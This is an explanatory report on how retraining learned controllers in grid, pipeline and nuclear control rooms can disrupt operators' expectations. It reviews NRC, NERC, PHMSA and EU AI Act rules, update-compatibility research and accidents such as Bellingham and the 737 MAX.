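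In a stepwise modernisation, much of what the crews test at one stage remains in place at the next, so evidence tends to accumulate as the control room nears completion. A controller that the owner retrains indefinitely is never finished, and each retraining can make some of the earlier evidence obsolete.

### What nuclear regulators have said about AI that changes

In a 2024 paper, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warned that confirmation of earlier performance can become obsolete. They also observed that existing engineering standards were not written with AI in mind. They suggest that a company wanting an AI system to help reactor operators make decisions should identify the standards that apply, find the gaps and decide how to deal with the remaining risk. However, they describe the paper as neither requirements nor guidance, so a company cannot comply with it as it would with a regulation.

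The regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. As autonomy increases, people may have less time to respond to a fault. Even where a failure would have little effect on safety, the regulators expect the owner of a more autonomous system to keep it consistent with a "pre-determined change control and notification process", which presumably means agreeing in advance how to make changes and whom to tell. They don't go into this much detail, but for the voltage controller, such a process might require engineers to measure the switching delay in every release and notify the crews if it changed by more than a few seconds. Notifying the crews would still be a weaker safeguard than testing them.

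They also suggest designing training programmes that can adapt as the AI evolves, and teaching operators to recognise its failures, take control from it and put it back into service. But they doubt that developers can gain significant assurance about the safety of most AI systems from testing alone, because the systems have too many possible internal states. Their doubt concerns software tests, but it applies at least as strongly to crew tests, which can cover far fewer situations.

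The US NRC has begun to look for places where its existing rules and guidance do not suit AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a set of slides by an NRC data scientist, summarises a contractor's study that identified potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. The study grouped the gaps into eight categories, several of them relevant to a retrained controller. One covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, and another covers test programmes before and during a plant's start-up that may omit AI. Training and human factors engineering appear together under "miscellaneous". The contractor also found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps.

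The NRC working group that considered the study preferred new guidance to either starting a new rulemaking or making no change, and recommended that each technical area choose the form of guidance that suits it. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. A company that wanted to retrain a control-room AI every month would therefore probably have to work out its approach with the NRC case by case, starting with meetings before it applied.

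The question was still open a year later. The NRC (2026) scheduled its seventh AI workshop for 15 September 2026, with updates on its regulatory work and research, and invited feedback "to inform future regulatory approaches".

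## How are grid and pipeline controllers updated, and under what rules?

The NRC accepts nuclear plant control rooms based on crew tests, but no US regulator does this for grid or pipeline control rooms. Companies follow separate rules on operator training, cyber security and pipeline control rooms. In the EU, a general AI law will soon apply as well, and it is the only one of these rules that explicitly covers software that keeps learning.

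How an update affects a crew depends partly on what the software does. A forecasting model predicts quantities such as tomorrow's load. An advisory system recommends actions that an operator may accept or refuse. A closed-loop controller acts, measures the result and acts again without waiting for an operator. US grid operators have described using machine-learning software mostly for forecasting.

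### Forecasts and advice on the grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, gives one of the fuller accounts from a grid operator in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). By August 2025 it had two learned forecasting tools, one for the charge left in the grid's batteries and one for large loads that can adjust their consumption. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

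Each tool averages the forecasts of seven kinds of model, and an eighth adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging limits the effect of retraining any one model. If one of the seven changes its forecast by 700 MW and the others stay the same, the average moves by 100 MW. Averaging helps less if engineers retrain all seven on the same new data, because the forecasts may then all move in the same direction.

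The tools issue new forecasts every hour, but ERCOT does not say how often it retrains them or who approves a new version. It writes that machine-learning models need a lot of tuning "on a continuous basis", especially as the grid is changing, sometimes very fast, and that few of its staff are prepared to do this work.

ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect errors in the data behind market prices. Some of these errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, appears only among the possible uses. One of these is to speed up the calculation of how to run the grid economically within its security limits. That calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies.

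Other companies have published similar uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026) is a presentation for the Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE), which oversees compliance with grid reliability standards in the ERCOT region. It lists load forecasting, inspecting lines with drones, monitoring vegetation by satellite, and estimating how much current a line can safely carry. In its diagram of real-time use, an operator reviews each prediction before anyone makes a decision.

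Dziho also built a small demonstration model that flags points on a distribution network where the voltage is likely to be poor. Of 45 test points, 21 were at risk. The model flagged 16 of them, missed five and raised two false alarms, for an accuracy of 84%. Operators who used such a tool for long enough might learn which places it tends to miss and check those themselves. A retrained version could have the same accuracy but miss five different places, so the operators would be checking the wrong ones. This could happen even though the software only gives advice.

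Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes eGridGPT, a more ambitious advisory system that the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing to help control-room operators. It combines a language model with simulations of the grid, and one intended use is sorting through 1,000 alarms an hour. In an example of a related alarm tool, the software proposes steps such as rerunning a power-flow calculation or redispatching generation, and the operator answers yes or no to each.

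An operator who answers yes or no all day may come to rely on the software's usual behavior as much as on its reasons. If an update changed which problem the software presented first, an operator who expected the most urgent one at the top could lose time. Kroposki asks how researchers can validate AI's performance and ensure it is trustworthy, but does not give a retraining schedule or say who would approve a new version. His list of future control-room functions includes automation "especially in emergency condition", when a crew would have the least time to discover that the software had changed.

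Security rules may slow updates somewhat. According to Kroposki, the current rules allow no cloud services, so the laboratory designed eGridGPT to run on a company's own computers. ERCOT is more cautious, writing that the definitions in the rules may need revision before it can properly use cloud computing for protected systems. A vendor can replace a model in the cloud without the customer installing anything, but updating software on a company's own computers usually requires an installation that someone at the company knows about.

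### Learned software that acts on equipment

Closed-loop control with learned software is much rarer on transmission grids, at least in published accounts. The HADREC project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. The French grid operator RTE has run public competitions in which learned controllers operate simulated networks. Both are research, and neither shows how a company would update such a controller in service.

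A Chinese prototype is closer to the invented voltage controller. In 2020, engineers described reinforcement-learning software at the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power, part of State Grid. The software was designed to regulate voltage and reduce transmission losses, and exchanged data with the centre's main operating software every five minutes. The engineers combined offline training with periodic online training, so they evidently meant the parameters to change after installation. They do not appear to have published how often a new version would replace the old one, who would approve it or what the operators would be told to expect.

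The nearest industrial case of a learned controller in regular service is at a chemical plant in Japan. In early 2022, Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, used a reinforcement-learning controller to run a distillation column there for 35 days. The controller set valves that experienced staff had previously adjusted by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked. After about a year of trials, including a restart after a maintenance shutdown, the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023.

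The distillation column example shows that a company can keep a learned controller in service through changing seasons. It provides little evidence about frequent retraining, because the companies do not appear to have published a retraining interval or an approval procedure. A column is also a single piece of equipment in one plant, so its staff have far fewer possible situations to learn than a transmission crew.

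Pipeline leak detection software compares measured flow and pressure with the values expected from an intact pipeline, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Vendors increasingly offer versions that learn the normal pattern from data. These systems are advisory, because operators usually decide whether an alarm is real and whether to shut down the line, but retraining can still change the operators' work. A retrained version that raises fewer false alarms may also take longer to detect a small leak, and an operator used to the old version may be too confident that no alarm means no leak.

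Compressor optimisation is closer to control, because the software selects which compressors to run and how fast, usually to save fuel, and either recommends the settings or applies them itself. Pipeline companies seldom publish how they retrain this software or who approves a new version. So monthly retraining of a closed-loop controller on a grid or pipeline is still mostly a future possibility, although forecasting teams already retrain on similar schedules.

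### What NERC has published about AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. The standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and companies that violate them can be penalized. In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, with a chapter on human factors and a survey of the industry. The white paper presented human-factors issues to the companies that run control rooms, but it is not enforceable and created no new duty to test AI systems with their crews.

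NERC's later work on AI appears to deal mostly with security. In January 2026 it released a review of its cyber-security standards. Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th among the risks in its survey, behind old equipment, insecure communication protocols and drones used as weapons, according to Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026). The main recommendations that Texas RE summarises include wider use of multi-factor authentication. An approved update that misleads a crew is a different problem because it involves no attack.

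Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk to its region. Dziho warns that AI will create reliability risks if companies don't manage it, and recommends human review and fitting AI into the existing NERC standards. If companies follow this advice, what they must do after updating an AI controller will depend largely on those standards.

### The 1999 Bellingham pipeline rupture

Rules on changing a control system exist partly because even routine computer work can leave operators unable to use it. In an accident that involved no AI, a petrol pipeline belonging to the Olympic Pipe Line Company ruptured in Bellingham, in the US state of Washington, on 10 June 1999. It spilled about 237,000 gallons (900,000 litres) into a creek. The petrol caught fire about an hour and a half later and killed two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man.

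Olympic's operators ran the pipeline through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects measurements from the line and sends commands to its pumps and valves. Shortly before the rupture, an employee added records to a database on the SCADA computers that were running the pipeline. The system then slowed and stopped responding to commands. The operators were switching a delivery to another destination at the time and could not start a pump that would have helped lower the pressure. A valve further down the line closed, and the resulting pressure wave burst the pipe where excavation work had damaged it years earlier.

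The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named several causes, including the excavation damage, Olympic's decision not to dig up and examine the pipe where an inspection had shown defects, its failure to test safety devices properly at a new facility, and its practice of developing the database on the live system. The NTSB concluded that the operator could probably have prevented the pressure increase if the computers had kept responding.

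The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that pipeline companies develop and test changes on a separate, offline system, checking both that a change was free of errors and that it created no other problems for the people operating the pipeline. The second check matters most for a retrained controller. The database records at Bellingham were meant to have no effect on the operators' work, and someone who checked only whether the new records were correct could easily have missed the effect they had.

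The comparison is limited because the Bellingham system stopped working and operators knew within minutes that something was wrong, while the 10-second voltage controller would respond promptly and appear to work normally. An offline system would protect a control room from an update that crashes its computers, but it would reveal the shorter delay only if somebody measured it or had operators work with the new version.

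### Verifying grid operators after a task changes

NERC's standard on operator training is the closest the US grid rules come to requiring retesting. *PER-005-2*, which appears to be the current version, requires each company that operates a transmission grid to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, using a documented method, and then build its training programme around that list.

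The company also has to verify at least once that each operator can perform every task assigned to them. If it adds or modifies a task, NERC gives it six months to verify that its operators can perform that task. The previous version of the standard gave the same six months.

Under the grid rule, whether the retrained voltage controller requires verification depends on how detailed the company's own task list is. A typical entry might be "monitor and control voltage". The crew still have to do that after the retraining, so the company could reasonably conclude that no task has changed and there is nothing to verify. If the entry were "take over voltage control when the controller fails to switch within 60 seconds", shortening the delay to 10 seconds would clearly modify the task. The nuclear guidance would apply to the shorter delay because it covers changes to the dynamics of a task.

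Verification under this standard shows that a particular person can do a task. An assessor might watch an operator at work or ask them to explain the steps. This does not test whether the control room's design makes the task unreasonably hard. If several operators fail, a company may conclude that they need more instruction when the real problem is the controller. A suitably designed simulator exercise could test both the operator and the design, but the six-month rule doesn't require one.

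Suppose a company releases a new controller version every month and accepts that the 1 January version has modified a task. It then has six months, until 1 July, to verify its operators. By the end of June it will have released five more versions, and operators who complete their verification that month will presumably use the June version. The company will have shown that they can work with a controller that is about to be replaced, and it may never have checked anyone on the January version while that version was running.

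If every monthly release modified a task, about six verification periods would be open at any time. The company might close them all with one exercise every six months. That could be sensible if the versions differed little, but each crew would work for months with behaviour they had not been verified on. The six-month period makes more sense for new equipment that stays in place for years, because most of its service life comes after the verification.

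So the standard might require some check of the operators after the 10-second release, if the company recognised the change as a modified task. It would not require a test before the release or a test on a simulator running the new version.

### Configuration changes under the grid's security rules

Another NERC standard, CIP-010, covers changes to the computer systems that the grid depends on. It is meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes that could lead to misoperation or instability. Most of its requirements apply to systems that NERC classifies as high or medium impact, so they cover large control centres.

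The version in force, CIP-010-4, relies on a baseline, which is a record of each system's operating system, installed software, security patches and open network ports. Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the company must authorise the change and determine which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, the company must check that those controls still work and update the baseline.

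Whether a retraining changes the baseline may depend on how the engineers deliver the new parameters. If they package them as a numbered software release, the version number changes and the company has to authorise the release. If the controller loads its parameters from a data file, the software version can stay the same, and the company might decide that the baseline has not changed, even though the crew would face the same new behaviour as with a numbered release.

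The next version will focus more narrowly on security. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 modified security standards (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026), mainly to accommodate virtualization, in which several simulated computers share one physical machine. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) predicts that some of the most significant practical changes will be in CIP-010. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives a start date of 1 April 2028, but the formula it quotes, the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026, seems to lead to 1 July.

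Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a company has to authorise a change only if it alters the behaviour of a cyber-security control, such as passwords, malware protection or network access. The company defines which changes meet this condition, though NERC lists software updates among those that may. Shortening a delay from 60 seconds to 10 would alter the voltage controller's behaviour, but it would not normally affect a password or a firewall. The company might therefore need less authorisation for a retraining in 2028 than it does now.

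The testing requirements also focus on security. For a high-impact system, the company must test an authorised change before it goes live. It can use a test environment that differs as little as possible from the real one, and must document any differences and how it allowed for them. This resembles the nuclear requirement that a simulator represent the plant. But the test only has to show that the change does not harm the required security controls, so a voltage controller that waited ten minutes to switch, or never switched, could pass.

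When a vendor supplies the new model as software, the utility must also verify who supplied it and that nobody altered it in transit, if the vendor provides a way to do so. These checks protect against a counterfeit model, but they do not help a crew when a genuine model behaves differently from the one it replaced.

The standard also requires companies to monitor high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days. With monthly retraining, a version could enter service just after one check and leave before the next. This hardly matters for authorised releases, since the company will have its own records of them. But if a vendor or an engineer replaced the parameters without permission, the crew might work with an unapproved version for its whole time in service before anyone checked. A controller with online learning would differ at every check, so the company would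 have to decide in advance whether to treat the controller's learning as an authorised change.

Neither the current nor the new version of CIP-010 requires a test with operators at any stage, but the standard could still be useful to somebody planning such tests. The records of authorised changes would often show when a new controller version entered service. The utility could also use the test environment to measure how long the voltage controller waits, though it would have to add that measurement itself.

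### US pipeline control rooms

The US pipeline rules come closer to the crew's daily work. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) has two very similar regulations on control rooms, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas pipelines and 49 CFR 195.446 for pipelines carrying oil, petrol and other hazardous liquids. Both use "controller" for the person at the console and "operator" for the company, but in this report "operator" still means the person.

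Suppose a learned controller runs the compressors on a gas pipeline. When pressure drops at a delivery point, the reference version waits ten minutes before speeding up the nearest upstream compressor. Operators have come to use those ten minutes to find out whether a customer is taking more gas or the line is leaking. After retraining, the controller waits only two minutes. It keeps the pressure steadier, so it does better on the measure its engineers care about, but the falling pressure that would have alerted an operator to a leak now disappears eight minutes sooner.

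PHMSA requires a point-to-point check when a pipeline company adds or moves field equipment, or makes other changes to equipment or displays that affect safety. In this check, somebody compares what the display shows with what the equipment in the field is doing. Retraining an AI controller changes neither the equipment nor the display, so the company probably would not have to do a check. If it did one anyway, the check would find nothing wrong, because each compressor would still be connected to the correct symbol on the screen.

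The provisions on managing change are broader. A gas pipeline company must establish communication between the control room, management and field staff when it plans physical changes to equipment or configuration. It must also seek the control room's participation before making significant changes to the pipeline's hydraulics or configuration. The liquid pipeline regulation refers companies to an industry standard on managing control-room changes and also requires coordination on physical changes.

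A careful gas company might treat a new way of running its compressors as a significant hydraulic change and so bring in someone from the control room, who might well ask what happens to the ten minutes. This could catch the problem before the release and would cost far less than a simulator test. But the company would first have to know that the timing had changed, and the person it brought in would be judging the new version without having worked with it.

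The training requirements are the only part of the rule that mentions simulators. Companies must train operators to recognise abnormal conditions, using either a computerised simulator or a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an event. They must review the training content every calendar year, no more than 15 months apart, and check at similar intervals whether operators have enough time to analyse and respond to alarms. A controller retrained monthly could go through 15 versions between two training reviews. The rule doesn't require the simulator to contain the current version, and a tabletop exercise would probably rely on the instructor's memory of how the controller behaves.

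Separate qualification rules require companies to tell people about changes that affect their safety-related tasks and to reassess anyone they have reason to believe is no longer qualified. For the compressor controller, the first requirement could lead the company to send a notice about the shorter delay. The company would more likely reassess someone after a mistake than in time to prevent it.

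A pipeline company could therefore comply with all these rules without letting any operator try the new version before its release. Unlike the grid's security standard, the rules do require companies to involve the control room in some changes. PHMSA could make this requirement more useful for learned controllers by extending it to software changes that affect the timing or choice of actions, even if the equipment stays the same.

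### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its most detailed duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines are not on this list.

Whether the voltage controller counts as a safety component is debatable. The Act's definition covers components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. A stalled voltage controller might contribute to a blackout, which can endanger people. But an explanatory passage describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not necessary for it to function. A utility could argue that its controller falls outside this category because it is part of the grid's ordinary operation.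 If that argument succeeded, a backup device that guards against bad voltages could, oddly, face stricter rules than the controller that sets them.

If the controller is high-risk, its provider (generally the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment. For energy supply, the provider does this without an outside body. The provider must show, among other things, that people can effectively oversee the system. Those people must be able to understand its relevant abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

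The utility that uses the controller must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A test with crews would be good evidence that they can exercise it, but the Act doesn't specifically require one. A provider could try to meet the oversight requirement with design documents, instructions and its own trials.

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. A change made after the system enters service counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

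The 10-second version keeps the same purpose. The provider presumably planned to retrain the controller, but it could hardly have planned to change a delay it had not noticed. If the shorter delay leaves a crew too little time to recognise a stall or block the controller, it affects human oversight, and the change is probably substantial. The provider would then have to assess the controller again. But if it believed that the crew could still oversee the new version, it could decide that no new assessment was necessary, and the Act would not require it to check that belief with operators first.

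A utility that retrains a purchased controller itself legally becomes its provider if the retraining amounts to a substantial modification and the controller remains high-risk. It then takes over the provider's duties, which it may not expect. The rule gives utilities a reason to find out exactly what an update changes, but it might also tempt some to interpret "substantial" narrowly.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. US medical-device regulators use a similar arrangement, the predetermined change plan. Article 43(4) is aimed at online learning, but a provider that retrains offline every month can get much the same result from the general definition of a substantial change by planning the changes in its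 first assessment.

Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification then largely depends on how precisely the provider describes the changes. If the provider documents that retraining may alter the switching delay to anything between 5 and 90 seconds, both the 60-second and the 10-second versions are within that range, so the retraining would not be a substantial modification. If the provider had allowed only 50 to 70 seconds, the 10-second version would fall outside the range and could require a new assessment. The narrower range is far more useful to a crew, but the provider has a commercial reason to choose the wider one.

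The Act also requires the provider to list any predetermined changes in the instructions for use, so the utility should know that the delay may vary. A crew told to expect a delay of 5 to 90 seconds would still not know when to take over from a stalled controller. To be sure it had stalled, they would have to wait the full 90 seconds, even if the current version normally acts after 10.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for energy supply and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery. High-risk systems in service before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that installed the voltage controller in November 2027 and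 kept retraining it every month would have to decide whether any of the retrainings significantly changed its design.

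## Can an update that improves the controller make its operators perform worse?

A control room's performance depends on the controller and the crew together. In experiments with simple AI assistants, people and their assistants sometimes did worse together after the assistant improved. The rules for grids and pipelines mostly leave the owner to decide whether a retraining matters to the crew, and an owner whose new version makes fewer errors may see no reason to check.

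Yes, because operators' habits are based on how the controller behaved before the update. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how people who repeatedly use an AI system see it succeed and fail, and gradually form expectations about when it will help or mislead them. Those expectations guide how much they rely on it. An experienced operator mostly checks the controller in situations where it has failed before. If an update removes some old failures and adds a few elsewhere, the operator will keep checking cases that no longer need it and will miss the new failures.

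### An experiment with a fallible assistant

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with its users' experience. Their workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor using software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

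To test the idea, the researchers hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a game. Each worker had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, with recommendations from an AI assistant called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The worker could instead choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them and could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

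Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A worker who accepted every recommendation would have earned nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%, in a different way for each of three groups:

- For one group, Marvin still made its errors on the same kind of object, but less often.
- For another, the errors shrank to part of the old area, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares only.
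- For the last group, Marvin began to fail on some objects that it used to get right.

Compared with no update, workers did better with the update that only removed errors, but those who faced new errors did worse, even though their assistant had become more accurate.

The payments help explain this result. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, that worker could therefore gain at most 15 cents from the update, less than the cost of accepting one wrong recommendation. The researchers chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the new errors might have done no harm under a milder one. The heavy penalty seems more realistic for a control room, where missing a failure is usually much worse than making an unnecessary check.

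The workers' performance dropped after the update but levelled off again as they learned the new pattern. They had unusually good conditions for learning, though, because they saw the result of every decision, while a crew might wait a year to see how a new version stalls.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

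*C* = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

Suppose engineers run two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version is right on 900 and the new one on 940, but the new one is wrong on 30 cases that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
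| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The new model is correct on 870 of the 900 cases the old model got right, so compatibility is 96.7%. The 30 new failures fall where operators have learned to trust the model. Operators who knew exactly which 100 cases the old model got wrong, and checked only those, would have caught all of its failures but would catch only 30 of the new model's 60. The model would fail less often, but uncaught failures would rise from 0 to 30.

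Real operators know a model less well than this. Suppose they caught 80 of the old model's 100 failures and missed 20. If the new model keeps 30 of those failures and adds 30 new ones that all escape the operators, they would miss about 6 of the old failures and all 30 new ones, for a total of 36. The update would then do harm overall only if operators used to catch more than about 57% of the old failures. An incompatible update could therefore do the most harm to the crews who know their controller best, while a crew who hardly checked the old version would benefit.

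A score of 96.7% is less reassuring than it may seem, because in this example the score could not have been below 93.3%. The new model makes only 60 errors, and if all of them were new, compatibility would be 840/900. The actual score is halfway between that minimum and 100%. An owner with an accurate controller would learn more from the share of the new version's errors that are new, which is half in this case.

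Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with a particular person's mental model. Under this definition, a new error matters only if it occurs where the person trusted the old model and was right to. For instance, if operators always check switching near a maintenance team, new errors there may do no harm. But the definition is hard to apply to a controller that several crews share, because each crew may have learned to trust it in different situations.

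The researchers also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. They trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict whether offenders would reoffend, whether hospital patients would die and whether borrowers would fail to repay. The larger dataset always produced a better model, but average compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%, so better overall performance does not guarantee compatibility. Monthly retraining would normally change the training data far less, so a grid controller would probably score higher.

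### Why a controller needs a broader measure

The score was designed for models that give an answer a person can mark right or wrong. An updated voltage controller that switches after 10 seconds instead of 60 could score 100%, because both versions keep the voltage within limits. The updated controller might also use different equipment to correct the same problem, and the score would count both versions as right even though the crew would see an unfamiliar action.

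Engineers would need to compare at least which action each version of the controller takes, when it takes it, and what the operators see when it fails. They would have to allow small differences, since a delay of 61 seconds is unlikely to confuse an operator who expects 60. They should also report each kind of change separately. Otherwise, close agreement in thousands of routine cases could hide a large change in the few cases that require a takeover.

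Recorded data are not enough for this comparison if the controller acts on equipment. Once the new version takes a different action, the grid responds differently, and the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Engineers can use recordings to compare the first action in each case, but they need a simulation to compare later actions.

### Can people tell when an update has made things worse?

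A crew could avoid some of this harm by noticing that an update is bad and asking for the old version back. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can do this with a simulated agent trained by reinforcement learning, which moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They recruited 308 people online, without requiring expertise, and included 280 in the analysis.

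The participants first played the game. Over five rounds, they then watched the agent and corrected its moves, after which the software proposed replacing it with whichever agent, from a set trained in advance, agreed most with the corrections. One group only received a notice that the agent had been updated. The other groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. They compared the agents on the board where they had made their corrections, on a random board, or on a board chosen to maximize the difference in the agents' scores.

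The updates usually helped. In the group that received only a notice, the new agent had a better average score across 18 test boards in 65% of cases. When an update had made the agent worse on average, people who saw the contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. They often assumed that the agent had improved, even though the researchers had told everyone that an update could make it worse.

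The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. On updates that helped, people who saw it made the right local choice 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the contrasting board. Participants also rated the familiar board as more helpful for seeing how their corrections had changed the agent. A utility that demonstrated each new controller on last month's most memorable disturbance might therefore please its operators while giving them a false impression of how the controller behaves in other situations.

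The participants may have been especially inclined to expect improvement because the updates followed their own corrections. Grid operators would usually have no such stake in a retraining. The experiment tested whether people could choose the better agent, not how well they worked with a new agent after learning the old one's behaviour. It supports showing operators where two versions differ most, but does not show that this would prevent a late takeover. Engineers would also need to choose scenarios by how much the controller's behaviour differs between versions, since a change in timing might barely affect the score.

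Telling people about an update may help somewhat. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek and colleagues in which even a simple notice of an update helped to restore trust after an AI system had failed. But a notice could do harm if it restored operators' trust in a controller when the update had introduced new failures.

### Training a new version to avoid new errors

Engineers can also try to prevent new errors during the retraining. A training algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Ordinary loss takes no account of the previous version, so an error in a familiar place costs the same as an error in a new one. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

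*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λ* × *D*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss and *D*, called dissonance, is the same loss counted only on the cases the old model got right. The engineers choose *λ*, the weight on *D*. With *λ* = 2, an error on a case the old model got right adds three times as much to the total loss as an equally bad error on a case it got wrong.

Making an update more compatible with the old model reduces its accuracy somewhat. In the researchers' tests on offenders, patients and borrowers, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but further gains reduced it much more. Penalising new errors also worked better than training the new model to imitate the old one, because imitation tended to reproduce the old model's mistakes and poorly calibrated confidence.

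Losing a little accuracy could still be worthwhile. In the 1,000-case example, suppose engineers use the penalty and get a model that is right on 930 cases instead of 940. It makes only 10 new errors instead of 30, so its compatibility is 98.9%. Operators who checked exactly the cases that the old model got wrong would miss 10 failures instead of 30, even though the model would make 10 more errors overall. If nobody supervised the model, the version with 940 right answers would be better.

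*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to individual users to try to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. In one set of results, the best variant for each of six user groups improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but one variant made it about 72% better for one group and 21% worse for another. Personalization is also less practical for a controller that acts on shared equipment, because the utility could hardly run a different version for each crew.

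A penalty can protect only the behaviour that engineers measure. If they count a switching action as correct whenever the voltage recovers, training can change the action's timing without penalty. They could add a penalty for changes in delay, but first they would have to know that the crews rely on that timing. Rare failures are also a problem because the training data may contain very few of them.

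The penalty at least adapts when the grid changes, provided the engineers use up-to-date data. If a new transmission line makes an old switching action wrong, the old version no longer gets that case right, so the penalty doesn't protect its behaviour there. But the operators still expect the old action, so they would need to learn about the change even though it was correct.

Bansal and colleagues see teaching users about each update as a useful addition but doubt that it is always practical. Learning about frequent updates would take experts a lot of time, one update can change many behaviours, and developers often cannot summarise the changes in a way people understand. Showing the model's confidence in each recommendation could also help, but those figures are often unreliable.

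### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents involving Boeing's 737 MAX show what can happen when designers change an automatic function without fully re-examining what they expect of the people supervising it. The aircraft's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could bring the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Boeing made the important changes before airlines received the aircraft, so this was not an update in service.

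Boeing originally intended MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres but extended it to lower speeds during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international team of aviation experts, reviewed the certification for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the letter introducing JATR's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team's chairman described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

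On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The flight recorder shows more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes before the crash, which killed all 189 people on board. Another faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

Boeing had considered how pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots assessed one in a simulator. After Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, pilots evaluated the hazards again, and Boeing still classified them as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

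The simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the tests had none of these distractions. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately.

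According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had not used the simulator to test repeated MCAS activations or the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement that MCAS could command at low speed. This is hard to reconcile with Boeing's statement to the NTSB that the tests included movement up to the maximum MCAS allowed, although that maximum may have been smaller when some of the tests took place.

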